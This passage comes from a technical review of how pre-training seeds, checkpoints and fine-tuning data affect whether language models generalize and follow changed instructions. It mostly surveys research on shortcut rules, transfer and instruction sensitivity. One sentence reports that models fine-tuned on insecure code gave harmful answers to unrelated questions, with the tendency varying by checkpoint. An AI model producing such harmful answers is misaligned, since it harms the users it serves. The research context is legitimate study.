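TP and TN count the sentences the model correctly labels 1 and 0, and FP and FN count those it wrongly labels 1 and 0. A score of 1 means the model always follows the linguistic rule, −1 means it always follows the surface rule, and 0 means it favours neither.

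Warstadt and colleagues pre-trained 12 RoBERTa models, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public RoBERTa-base, which they estimate was trained on about 30 billion words. Before comparing the models' preferences, they checked that the models could use each feature by fine-tuning them on tasks where only one rule fitted. Most models did almost perfectly, even on sentences built from new templates, but those trained on less than 100 million words handled two syntactic features badly. Warstadt and colleagues left out the results that depended on a failed check.

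The models' preference for the linguistic rule took much more pretraining data to develop. When both rules fitted the training data, the models pretrained on up to a billion words mostly followed the surface rule. Only RoBERTa-base followed the linguistic rule with any regularity, and even it often followed the surface rule. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", RoBERTa-base was the only model that usually followed the linguistic rule, although the word matched the labels perfectly.

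To measure weaker preferences, Warstadt and colleagues replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training sentences with ones whose labels fit only the linguistic rule. The billion-word models switched to the linguistic rule between 0.1% and 0.3%. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models needed between 0.3% and 1%, and the million-word models never switched completely.

The models differed in more than the amount of pre-training text. Only RoBERTa-base was also pre-trained on news and web pages, and Warstadt and colleagues chose the size of their own models separately for each amount of text. The trend among the 12 smaller models still makes it likely that more pre-training strengthens the preference. The preference also depended on the surface feature. Most models made little use of sentence length but strongly favoured a rule about whether the sentence was in title case. So even a base model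 with a good general record can rely on a particular surface feature that happens to match the labels in a dataset.

### How much variation comes from fine-tuning alone

Models with identical pre-training can also learn different rules. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models on HANS, which is designed to catch models that assume one sentence implies another whenever the two share their words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that relies on shared words will answer that it does.

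The 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples, and pairs of models gave the same answer on an average of 93.1% of those examples. On the HANS pairs that swap subject and object, their accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%. The runs differed only in the order of training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT, so pre-training cannot explain any of this spread.

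*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) compares the variation that comes from pre-training with the variation that comes from fine-tuning. The researchers pre-trained BERT 25 times, each time with different starting weights and a different order of the text, then fine-tuned each model five times. On the HANS examples where relying on shared words gives the wrong answer, two fine-tuned versions of the same BERT disagreed 11.7% of the time, and fine-tuned versions of different BERTs disagreed 18.1% of the time. About two-thirds of the disagreement therefore occurred even when pre-training stayed the same. The pre-training run still mattered, since accuracy on these examples varied by nearly 20 percentage points between runs. On a standard sentiment dataset, where the test examples resembled the training examples, the two rates were only 2.9% and 4.4%.

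Pre-training made a clearer difference in a test of gender bias, which measured how closely a model followed occupational stereotypes when guessing whom a pronoun refers to. Sellam and colleagues took five of their BERTs and trained 25 systems on each. One BERT stood apart from the other four. Its average bias score was 0.57, against 0.37 for the one they compared it with, and chance in the later training is unlikely to explain the difference. The base model's influence seems to depend on the behaviour being tested.

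### 278 models with nearly the same loss

The most thorough test so far uses an artificial world in which the right internal representation is known in advance. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) took the map positions of 5,175 cities and gave each city an arbitrary ID. They pre-trained small transformers on statements about the cities, such as dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728, which gives the distance between two of them. The data contained seven kinds of geometric statement but never the coordinates of any of these cities. To predict the statements well, a model has to learn something like a map.

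Yang and Park pre-trained 278 models that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data. They then fine-tuned every model on a new task, which was to output the angle between the line from the first of four given cities to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10 degrees. The four cities in each fine-tuning example were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The transfer test mixed cities from both regions, which had been mixed freely in pre-training but never in fine-tuning.

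The final pre-training losses all fell within a 5% band, but accuracy on the mixed examples ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Guessing would give 0.06, and always answering with the most common angle would give 0.10. Yang and Park counted a model as transferring only if it scored above 0.205, just above the best score among models whose pre-training had kept the two regions apart. By that standard, 62 models transferred and 216 did not. Only 15 scored 0.30 or more.

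In-distribution validation did not reveal most of this. The median accuracy on held-out examples from within one region was 0.89, and many models that scored near that level failed on mixed examples. Across all 278 models, validation accuracy had a correlation of 0.51 with transfer, but most models were so close to the ceiling that this score could not separate those that transferred well from those that transferred poorly.

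The small differences in pre-training loss do not explain the result either. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 models from earlier checkpoints, taking each model at the point where its held-out loss first reached a value common to all of them. Transfer still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. A model's transfer score from this checkpoint correlated at 0.84 with its score after full pre-training, so later training mostly preserved the models' ranking.

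Fine-tuning had less influence here than with BERT. When Yang and Park picked 43 pre-trained models at random and fine-tuned each ten times, the pre-training seed accounted for about 74% of the variance in transfer. In an earlier test with 14 fine-tuning runs per model, the figure was 90%, but they had chosen the seven models to cover the whole range of scores, which inflates the share. The two worst of those seven never scored above 0.10, the two best never scored below 0.31, and one in between ranged from 0.09 to 0.31.

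That may help reconcile this result with the BERT experiments. The order of the fine-tuning examples will rarely change the outcome if pre-training leaves a model with a strong tendency towards one rule, but small accidents can decide it if the model is almost evenly balanced between two. BERT may be near that balance on subject and object swaps, as RoBERTa-base seemed to be on many of the ambiguous tasks, but nobody has measured this directly.

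### Supplying the right representation

A correlation between seeds and transfer does not show what the good seeds have in common. Yang and Park suspected it was the representation, meaning the pattern of internal activity that stands for each city. To test whether a correct representation is enough, they used a learned linear map to turn each city's true coordinates into a vector of 128 numbers. Throughout pre-training and fine-tuning, they added this vector to the model's internal state at the end of the city's ID, in every layer after the first.

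| What the model received | Accuracy within a region | Accuracy on mixed examples |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| Shuffled coordinates | 0.87 | 0.17 |
| True coordinates | 0.97 | 0.90 |

The shuffled coordinates serve as a control, because any consistent vector might have improved transfer just by helping the model recognise that a string of digits is a single city. Shuffled coordinates did not improve transfer, so the gain came from the geometry. All three conditions used a somewhat different training set-up from the 278 models, so their scores are comparable only with each other.

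The experiment shows that a correct map is enough for good transfer on this task. Ordinary models never receive the true coordinates, so the result doesn't establish that the natural differences between seeds come from differences in their maps.

### Copying a representation and copying behaviour

Yang and Park therefore tried to move a representation from a good model, the teacher, into a bad one, the recipient. They continued the recipient's pre-training on ordinary text, with an added penalty

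‖h₅(x; θ) − h₅(x; θ_teacher)‖²,

where h₅ is the internal state after the fifth of the model's six layers, x is the text and θ stands for the weights. The penalty is zero when the two models represent the text identically. It stayed on during fine-tuning.

For comparison, they used standard distillation, which trains the recipient to predict the same next tokens as the teacher, with the same text and number of steps. They also repeated both procedures on a model whose pre-training data contained no statement linking the Americas to the rest of the world.

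| Accuracy on mixed examples | First recipient | Second recipient | Regions kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying predictions made the recipients behave more like the teacher. For the first two, the share of tokens on which recipient and teacher agreed rose from 0.81 to between 0.83 and 0.84. That increase is small, but even making the treatment five times stronger raised transfer only to 0.11 and 0.10. In this world, two models can make nearly the same predictions on pre-training text and still respond very differently to the same fine-tuning.

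The third recipient helps test the common hope that fine-tuning can supply whatever pre-training left out. Yang and Park took models that had kept the two regions separate and trained them further on all seven original tasks, now with cities from both regions. None of the 25 runs passed the threshold of 0.205, though the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. The new data included the missing facts, but they came too late for the models to join their two maps.

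Copying still left the recipients far below the 0.90 that true coordinates made possible, and they needed the teacher throughout. When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 before falling to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. A model's own transfer score was also an unreliable guide to its value as a teacher. Across 29 teachers, the recipients' gains followed the teachers' scores after fine-tuning with a penalty that kept the representation from changing quickly, but not their scores after plain fine-tuning, where the correlation was −0.21.

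### Whether fine-tuning reuses what the model has

That penalty matters because fine-tuning can fit the same examples in more than one way. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) argue that fine-tuning usually makes a minimal change, which they call a wrapper, to an ability the model already has. If the existing ability computes f(x), the fine-tuned model computes g(f(x)), where g is the wrapper.

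One of their tasks shows how a wrapper can fit the fine-tuning data and still give wrong answers on other inputs. Suppose a model can already count how often the letter a occurs in a string, and someone fine-tunes it to count b instead. If every training string has exactly three more b's than a's, the model can keep counting a's and add three. It will get every validation example right if those strings have the same surplus, but it will fail on strings with a different one. Jain and colleagues call an ability like this weakly relevant to the new task. An ability is strongly relevant if some wrapper around it gives the right answer on everything the task covers, including cases missing from the fine-tuning data.

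They worked with transformers that had simple programs compiled into them, small models trained on artificial grammars, and language models trained on a dataset of short stories. The wrappers were often confined to a small part of the network, and the original behaviour could be restored by removing a few weights or neurons, or by training for a few more steps on the old task. An ability that seems to have disappeared after fine-tuning may therefore still be in the model. Attaching the word "Horizontal" to an existing ability to recognise sentiment would also be a wrapper, though nobody has looked for one in the tweet models.

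When the base model has no suitable ability for fine-tuning to build on, it may fit the training examples by distorting its internal maps. This seems to have happened in the models that transferred poorly in Yang and Park's experiments. Models whose weights changed less in total during fine-tuning tended to transfer better (correlation −0.40). To test this explanation, Yang and Park fine-tuned all 278 models again with a penalty that held each model's fifth-layer states close to their recent values, and they updated those reference values periodically.

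Plain fine-tuning had brought most models close to the maximum validation accuracy. With the penalty, validation accuracy ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with transfer rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Models with poor representations could no longer fit the task, so a low validation score became a warning sign of poor transfer. The method takes some tuning, because holding the states close to their original values throughout, instead of updating the target, made transfer worse for two good models when the penalty was strong.

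### The same test on language models

The city experiments don't involve changed instructions, and their models are tiny by current standards. Yang and Park did repeat the copying experiment on Pythia, a family of public language models, using versions with 160 million and 410 million parameters. Each size has ten pre-training runs that differ only in their seed. The new task used invented people, cities and countries. The fine-tuning data gave the home city of each of 400 people and the country of each city, but included the question of which country a person lived in for only 240 of them. Yang and Park then tested the models on that question for the other 160.

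After plain fine-tuning, the ten smaller models scored between 0.21 and 0.32, and the ten larger ones between 0.30 and 0.54. Copying a strong teacher model's representation into the weakest small model raised its score from 0.22 to 0.40, while a control that held the weak model to its own original representation raised it only to 0.26. In the larger models, copying from layers 20 and 22 (of 24) beat this control in 22 of 24 combinations of teacher, recipient and settings. Copying the teacher's predictions again did little, even though teacher and recipient ended up agreeing on 92–96% of tokens.

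Copying from early layers didn't work. For the larger models, Yang and Park chose deeper layers and weaker penalties after their first settings failed. They also reported each run's best score on the test questions, so the absolute scores are probably a little high. The comparison with the control is still fair because they treated the control the same way. It is unknown whether the seed matters as much in a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

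### Checkpoints from the same run

In May 2026, Wen, Wu and colleagues reported in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* that larger models can repeatedly gain and lose a general rule during a single pre-training run. They tested checkpoints from two open model families, OLMo3 (7 and 32 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 and 70 billion).

Most of the tests use prompts whose examples fit two rules. In one test, the prompt gives a few subtractions and additions whose correct answers happen to be 1, 2 and 3, then asks for 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, and one that does the arithmetic answers 8. OLMo3 32B got 81% of these questions right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pre-training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Over the same period, its accuracy on ordinary tests of sentiment, topic, arithmetic and general knowledge changed smoothly.

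Wen and colleagues also reversed the labels of the examples in the prompt, so that positive reviews were labelled "negative". This resembles the inverted instruction in the tweet experiment, but the examples convey the reversal and there is no fine-tuning. On a dataset of long film reviews, the smaller models always scored below 50%, which means they mostly kept to the usual meaning of the labels. The larger models often followed the reversal, but only intermittently.

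Several simple explanations seem unlikely. Wen and colleagues compared the probabilities of the two candidate answers, so badly formatted output could not have caused the failures. A single further training step hardly changed the results, even with a very large learning rate, and averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings without removing them. They think that general and shallow solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of pre-training determines which one prevails. In a small experiment, they could stabilise the behaviour in either direction by choosing which data to continue training on. This supports the claim about pre-training text more than the claim about limited capacity.

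The swings affected fine-tuned models too. When Wen and colleagues fine-tuned different checkpoints on insecure code, the tendency to give harmful answers to unrelated questions came and went with the checkpoint. They also fine-tuned two OLMo3 32B checkpoints on mathematics, one that had done well on most of their tests (at 4.5 trillion tokens) and one that had done badly (at 4.9 trillion). The earlier checkpoint then did much better on science questions. It even transferred better than the final model, although further pre-training had improved performance on the mathematics itself. This comparison covers only one model and a handful of checkpoints, but it gives good reason not to assume that the last checkpoint is the best place to start.

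More pre-training still helps on the whole, particularly when instructions are reworded. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, fine-tuned checkpoints from throughout OLMo-1B's pre-training and tested each in three formats: the one used in fine-tuning, a plain instruction, and the bare input and output. Models fine-tuned from early checkpoints did much better in the fine-tuning format than in the other two. With later checkpoints, the plain instruction worked about as well as the fine-tuning format, but the bare format remained the worst.

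Some of the gains from pre-training appeared only after fine-tuning. On MNLI, scores before fine-tuning stayed at the same low level throughout pre-training, but when Sun and Dredze fine-tuned the checkpoints, the later ones did better. Two checkpoints that score the same on a task before fine-tuning may therefore perform differently after it.

Sun and Dredze conclude that fine-tuning leaves the ability to follow instructions intact. But their three formats all ask for the same answer, so a model that ignored the instruction could also have passed. When they changed the task itself, performance dropped at every stage of pre-training. Models fine-tuned on classification and then tested on writing tasks, such as summaries, scored on average 61% lower than the same checkpoints without fine-tuning. Sun and Dredze used one small model for the checkpoint comparisons and did not repeat the training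 with different seeds, so they could have missed swings like those in OLMo3.

### Two meanings of symmetry breaking

The equivariance argument concerns a symmetry between tokens, but the pre-training text breaks that symmetry. "Good" and "bad" occur in different contexts, so pre-training gives them different roles.

In *Learning Mechanism Underlying NLP Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning*, Tzach, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied a six-layer BERT pre-trained on Wikipedia. They hid words, recorded which wrong tokens the model guessed, and linked two tokens if the model mistook each for the other at least 5% as often as it got that token right. About 20,000 tokens had no links. Others formed groups with related meanings, such as the compass directions and the months. The group of months also included "can", which the model confused with "may". Some groups contained opposites. When the hidden word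 was "north", for example, the most common mistake was "south".

Groups like these cannot explain the tweet results by themselves, because Horizontal and Vertical are opposites just as Positive and Negative are. The relevant difference is more likely that Positive and Negative are already connected to sentiment, a connection that the confusion between tokens does not measure.

In Yang and Park's experiment, all 278 models were trained on the same text, so the text cannot explain why some transferred better than others. The starting weights and the order of the data determined which map each model formed, but neither did so alone. When Yang and Park combined the starting weights from ten runs with the data orders from the same ten, a run's original score did not predict how well its weights did with other orders, or how well its order did with other weights. They ran each combination only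 once, so they could have missed a weak effect of either the weights or the order.

Calling this symmetry breaking is a little loose. A true symmetry of a network, such as reordering the units in a layer along with their connections, changes the list of weights but not the network's output, and fine-tuning would affect both versions in the same way. The 278 models were equally good only in that their pre-training losses were almost equal.

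The two meanings imply different results from repeating the pre-training. Any large model trained on ordinary English will learn to distinguish "good" from "bad", whatever its seed. But another GPT-4o-mini, trained on the same data with a new seed, might pass the inverted test with a different set of labels.

### Choosing a base model

Anyone who can choose between base models should fine-tune several on the same data and compare them on inputs where the possible rules disagree. In Yang and Park's world, 62 of the 278 models passed the transfer threshold, so ten chosen at random would include at least one of them about 92% of the time. Each candidate needs more than one fine-tuning run, because the BERT results show that a single run can score unusually high or low by chance. The best candidate's score then needs checking on fresh examples.

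Pre-training loss is a poor way to rank the candidates, although using it would save most of this work. In Yang and Park's study, 15 models reached 0.30 on mixed examples, but only two of them were among the 27 models with the lowest loss, about as many as a random choice would give. General measures of a model's internal activity are not much better. Summaries of the geometry of the cities' representations had almost no correlation with transfer. Wen and colleagues tried measures of how simple a model's solution is, on the theory that simpler solutions generalise better. They got average correlations of 0.45 to 0.54 by picking the best layer each time, but a random measure reached 0.4 when its layer was picked the same way.

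A probe aimed at the task itself is more promising. Yang and Park gave the untuned models prompts for the angle task and fitted a linear formula to predict the correct angle from the internal state at the point where the answer should come. The 27 models where this worked best included seven of the 15 good ones. That is clearly better than chance, but the probe still misses more than half of the good models, and the sample is too small to prove that the probe beats ranking by loss.

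For the tweet task, the probe would have to recover the answer that the prompt requests, over a mixture of ordinary and inverted prompts that name the task. Recovering sentiment would not be enough, because both rules use it. Success would show that the model combines the text with the instruction before any fine-tuning. However, Warstadt and colleagues found that a model can represent a feature and still not use it after fine-tuning.

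Two other signals come from the fine-tuning itself. In the city experiments, accuracy after the first 4% of fine-tuning roughly ranked the models by how well they transferred. Validation accuracy under the penalty on changing representations was a better signal. When one model transferred and another did not, it ranked the one that transferred higher about 95% of the time. Neither signal requires out-of-distribution examples. Neither has yet been shown to work for changed instructions, so for now they are best used to narrow down the candidates before the full comparison.

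The choice of checkpoint should depend on the intended task. Wen and colleagues found that results on two sentiment datasets correlated at only 0.43 across checkpoints, and results on sentiment and topic at less than 0.1. A checkpoint that avoids shortcuts on one task may therefore use them on another. Probes and penalties on internal states also require access to the weights, which customers who fine-tune through a service like OpenAI's don't have. These customers can compare the base models on offer, but they can't start from an earlier pre-training checkpoint.

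## Testing a fine-tuned model with changed instructions

The most direct way to find out which rule a fine-tuned model follows is to change the prompt and compare the answers, though one can also ask the model what rule it learned. Some changes reveal much more than others. The table lists six changes for a model trained, under one fixed instruction, to write 1 for a positive text and 0 for a negative one.

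| Test | Example | Correct output | A model that ignores the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Assess the text below" | Same | Passes |
| Translation | Prompt and text in French | Same | Passes if it can judge French text |
| New layout | Text first and instruction last | Same | Passes if it can find the text |
| Renamed answers | "Write A for positive, B for negative" | Same judgement, new name | Fails |
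| Changed rule | "Write 1 if the text asks a question" | Different for some texts | Fails on those texts |
| Inverted rule | "Output the opposite" | Different for every text | Fails on every text it judges correctly |

### What a pass and a failure show

A model that passes the paraphrase test does not depend on the exact wording of its training prompt. Failure means either that the model depends on that wording or that the paraphrase changed the task slightly. "Is this text positive?" and "Is this text clearly positive?" can have different correct answers for a lukewarm review, so someone has to check that each paraphrase preserves the task before attributing a failure to the model.

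All the tweet models in *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation* passed the translation test, which shows that fine-tuning attached the labels to something the models represent in both languages. A model that fails may have learned a rule about English words, or it may just be poor at French. To find out which, the tester can ask the untuned model directly for the sentiment of the same French texts. The tester can also translate only the text, and then only the prompt, to see which causes the drop in performance.

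Rearranging a prompt without changing its information tests whether the model can find what it needs without relying on position or punctuation. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments* (2024), Aissi, Romac and colleagues trained models to act in two text-based worlds. Their prompt listed the possible actions, the goal, the current scene and the inventory on separate lines. In the world of household tasks, two small Flan-T5 models reached their goal more than 90% of the time with this prompt, compared with 45% at most before training. Their success dropped markedly when the researchers reordered the parts, put them in tags or rewrote them as ordinary prose. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (2025) found that training on several layouts reduced this problem on most of the datasets it tested.

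Renaming the answers doesn't change the judgement the model has to make, but the model must read the new names to answer correctly. Of the six tests, this is the gentlest one that a model will fail if it ignores its instruction. The test works only if the score depends on whether the model uses the new names. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, fine-tuned three GPT-2 models on film reviews with one prompt and tested them on others, including one meant for the labels "good" and "bad" instead of "positive" and "negative". Accuracy stayed high, and Raja and Vats concluded that the models had learned the meaning of the task. But their fine-tuned models chose between two fixed classes and never wrote a label, so they could not have failed by using the old words, and the test was in effect another paraphrase test.

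Changing a rule in the prompt tests the model only on inputs where the old and new rules give different answers. If only the values of the jack, queen and king change in a card game, for example, about a third of random four-card hands contain none of these cards and can't show which rule the model used. When the answers do differ, a correct one is good evidence that the model applies the rule in the prompt. A wrong one may mean that the model ignored the rule or that it couldn't apply it correctly.

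A model that fails the inverted rule may be ignoring the instruction or, like the smallest Qwen3.5 model, may have had trouble with the reversal before any fine-tuning. An explicit instruction ("write 0 for positive and 1 for negative") is easier to follow than "output the opposite". A model that follows only the explicit version is using the instruction but failing to work out what "opposite" requires.

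### Obeying the instruction and solving the task

Accuracy under a new instruction combines two abilities. A tester can separate them by scoring each answer separately on whether the new instruction permits it, whether it is correct under the new rule, and whether it would have been correct under the training rule.

| Permitted | Correct under new rule | Correct under old rule | Likely explanation |
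|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Usually | Rarely | The model follows the instruction and can do the task |
| Usually | Rarely | Rarely | The model follows the instruction but cannot do the new task |
| Rarely | Rarely | Usually | The model ignores the instruction and does the old task |
| Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | The new prompt has disrupted the model |

A high share of permitted answers does not show that the model has learned what the new labels mean. It can write "3" because the prompt asks for digits, without linking 3 to "left". If the new instruction inverts the rule but keeps the same two labels, both are permitted, so this score is of no use. The other two scores then add up to 100%, and it helps to count only the texts that the model labelled correctly under the ordinary instruction, as Farajidizaji and Raina did.

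### A changed rule that supervised fine-tuning failed

Separate scores like these have changed the interpretation of a well-known result. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai et al., 2025) compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. One task was a card game called General Points, where the player combines the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. Under the training prompt, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, and under the test prompt they counted as 11, 12 and 13. The other task was navigating city streets. The training prompt required compass directions such as "north", and the test prompt required relative ones such as "left".

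Chu and colleagues first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B a round of SFT on each task. They then continued training from that shared starting point with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation.

| Success under the changed rule | Starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
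| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures are percentages of correct steps, not completed routes. Most of the contrast between SFT and RL comes from SFT making performance worse, especially in navigation, since RL improved the card game by only about three points. Part of that gain depended on letting the model revise its answer after feedback. On the text version of the game, RL with one attempt improved success under the changed rule by 0.5 points, and RL with ten attempts by 6.

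Even on these tasks, RL's advantage depended on how much SFT the model had received first. Without any SFT, the base model wrote long, rambling answers that earned no useful reward, and every RL run on the text card game failed. A checkpoint that had already had too much SFT kept applying the training rule even after RL.

### The same failure with varied prompts

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, suspected that poor generalisation came from the data rather than the training method. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on General Points and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes onto targets but cannot pull them. The Sokoban training set contained 3,981 correct moves on a 6 × 6 grid with one box, and its prompt always used the names up, down, left and right. Three tests renamed the moves as digits, letters or arbitrary symbols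 (an asterisk for up, an ampersand for down, 1 for left and M for right), and the prompt stated the new names each time.

After training on answers alone, Qwen solved 98% of puzzles with the original names for the moves and none with any of the new ones. To see why, Lin and colleagues tracked how often its moves used the permitted names. Most did early in training, but the share then fell quickly. The researchers also built a "fake" environment, in which the prompt asked for digits but the game accepted only the old words. Qwen solved 93% of those puzzles, so it could still plan its moves but was ignoring the part of the prompt that named them.

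As with the tweet prompt, the names of the moves never varied in training, so nothing in the examples required the model to read them. Lin and colleagues therefore replaced the four names in every training example with randomly chosen words and stated the mapping in the prompt. A model could now fit the examples only by reading the mapping. They also tried chain-of-thought training, in which the examples contain worked reasoning before the answer, and an RL baseline. The results for Qwen were:

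| Training | Original names | Renamed moves, three tests | Fake environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.98 | 0 in all three | 0.93 |
| Answers, varied names | 0.91 | 0.84–0.92 | 0 |
| Reasoning | 1.00 | 0.22–0.80 | 0.03 |
| Reasoning, varied names | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0 |
| RL | 0.90 | 0.55–0.76 | 0 |

Varying the names lowered Qwen's score on the original puzzles by seven points but made it follow the new names almost as well as the old. Llama improved just as much, from 0 to between 0.85 and 0.91 on the renamed tests, and lost only one point on the original puzzles. Both models failed in the fake environment, as they should if they now follow their instructions.

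Reasoning alone was less reliable. Qwen solved only 22% of the puzzles with arbitrary symbols. Llama solved between 21% and 43% of the renamed puzzles and still succeeded on 32% in the fake environment. A model can evidently write out its reasoning and then give the move its old name. Reasoning did not replace varied prompts in Sokoban, though it may still make the sentiment task much easier to train in general, as the tweet researcher expected.

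Reasoning did improve performance on harder puzzles. With two boxes on the small grid, Qwen's success rate was 0.35 with answers only, 0.33 with varied names and 0.57 with reasoning. On a larger grid with two boxes, varied names alone reduced it from 0.19 to 0.09, but varied names and reasoning together raised it to 0.40. Learning to read the instruction seems largely separate from learning to solve a harder problem.

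### The card game again

General Points shows why a single accuracy score is not enough. Lin and colleagues trained on the rule that the jack, queen and king all count as 10, then tested with all three counting as 5, 7 or 12, or with the values 11, 12 and 13 that Chu and colleagues had used. Their varied training set mixed several mappings, such as 8 for all three cards, or 7, 8 and 9, with the mapping stated in each prompt.

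| Training | Qwen, value 10 | Qwen, value 5 | Qwen, 11–13 | Llama, value 10 | Llama, value 5 | Llama, 11–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| Answers, varied values | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Reasoning, varied values | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| RL | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.76 |

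After training on answers alone, both models did badly when the value changed to 5, but for different reasons. Llama scored 0.68 on a fake version of the test that stated a new value but marked answers by the old one, so it was still applying the rule from training. Qwen kept some of its ability to apply the new value. It scored 0.01 on the fake version, so many of its failures must have had another cause, such as faulty arithmetic.

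Varying the values in training fixed the test with 5 but hardly affected the test with 11, 12 and 13. No training hand had contained a number above 10, and the same models scored only 0.03–0.04 on hands that included a number from 14 to 19. The remaining failures therefore seem to reflect trouble with unfamiliar numbers more than failure to apply the rule. The same problem probably contributed to the low card-game scores that Chu and colleagues reported, because their test changed the rule and introduced new numbers at once. Lin and colleagues' claim that varied prompts effectively resolve those earlier failures is too strong for the card game as Chu and colleagues tested it, since good performance there also required training on reasoning.

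Some of the comparisons also give SFT an advantage. The reasoning examples came from Qwen3-8B after RL on the same tasks. It made 16 attempts per problem, and only the correct ones were kept. SFT on those examples can match or beat RL, but producing them required RL first. The RL baseline for Llama on Sokoban solved only 43% of the original puzzles, so its scores of 0.10–0.28 on the renamed ones are weak evidence of whether it used the instruction.

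Finally, Lin and colleagues chose which checkpoints to report by their average score on all the tests except the fake environment. This makes the scores somewhat optimistic, and someone without those tests could not have picked the same checkpoints. Success on the renamed tests usually rose briefly early in training before collapsing, so even where the reported score is zero, an earlier checkpoint might have obeyed the new names some of the time. The two-route example behaved the same way when the model partly followed the instruction at the start.

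Penalising changes to the model's weights, to keep it close to its starting point, slowed this collapse. With the strongest penalty, Llama solved 48–67% of the renamed Sokoban puzzles after training on answers with fixed names, but only 77% of the original ones. Training on answers with varied names gave better results on both the renamed and the original puzzles.

### Whether the training method matters too

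Lin and colleagues' results do not show that SFT and RL generalise equally well from the same data. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Generalization Spectrum*, made a fairer comparison between SFT and RL models that had learned the training examples equally well. They trained Qwen3-4B on 64 programming problems with solutions in Python. They then asked for the same programs in C++ and, separately, gave the model the same problems with a completely new story, which thoroughly paraphrases each problem without changing the required program.

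When each method had reached about 70% on the training problems, the SFT model solved 44% in C++ and the RL model 63%, compared with 24% for the untrained model. With a new story, the SFT model solved 29%, the same as the untrained model, while the RL model solved 43%. RL also improved performance on unrelated problems, from 22% to 34%. This is decent evidence that RL has an advantage when the training set is small and uniform, though Zhang and colleagues ran this comparison on only one base model.

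Models trained by RL still need testing. The agents that Aissi and colleagues trained by RL had trouble when only the layout changed, although those models were smaller and older. The length of training also matters. According to *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026), performance outside the training domain can fall early in SFT on long reasoning and later rise above its original level. In the Sokoban models trained on answers alone, it rose briefly and then collapsed. A tester who tries only one checkpoint could therefore underestimate the first kind of model or overestimate the second.

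### Measuring steadiness under paraphrase

So far the evidence suggests that training on one fixed prompt makes a model fragile. The falls in instruction sensitivity that Choi found look like the opposite. For a model with weights θ, this measure is

S(θ) = √[ Σₖ (Mₖ − M̄)² / (K − 1) ],

where K is the number of instructions, Mₖ is the model's score under instruction k and M̄ is the average of those scores. The weights stay fixed while the instruction changes, so S does not include the variation between training runs. It does not include the level of performance either. A model that scores 0.2 under every instruction has an S of zero, as does one that scores 0.9.

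Choi fine-tuned each model with a single instruction on 10,000 pairs of a search query and a passage. The passage was relevant in half of the pairs. One training instruction was short, and another added a detailed definition of relevance. The tests used ten paraphrases, none identical to a training instruction. GPT-5.5 drafted them, and Choi checked by hand that they required the same judgement. The score Mₖ measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the model ranked relevant passages near the top of a list. Each score after fine-tuning is an average over three runs.

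| Model | S before fine-tuning | S after, short instruction | S after, detailed instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.0905 | 0.0265 | 0.0299 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.0332 | 0.0143 | 0.0152 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0126 | 0.0086 | 0.0189 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.0086 | 0.0059 | 0.0083 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0174 | 0.0165 | 0.0155 |

Before fine-tuning, the smallest model's score ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 depending on the paraphrase. Fine-tuning more than halved S for both this model and the 4-billion-parameter model. Both also improved at the task, and the smallest model's score rose from an average of 0.37 to 0.50 or more.

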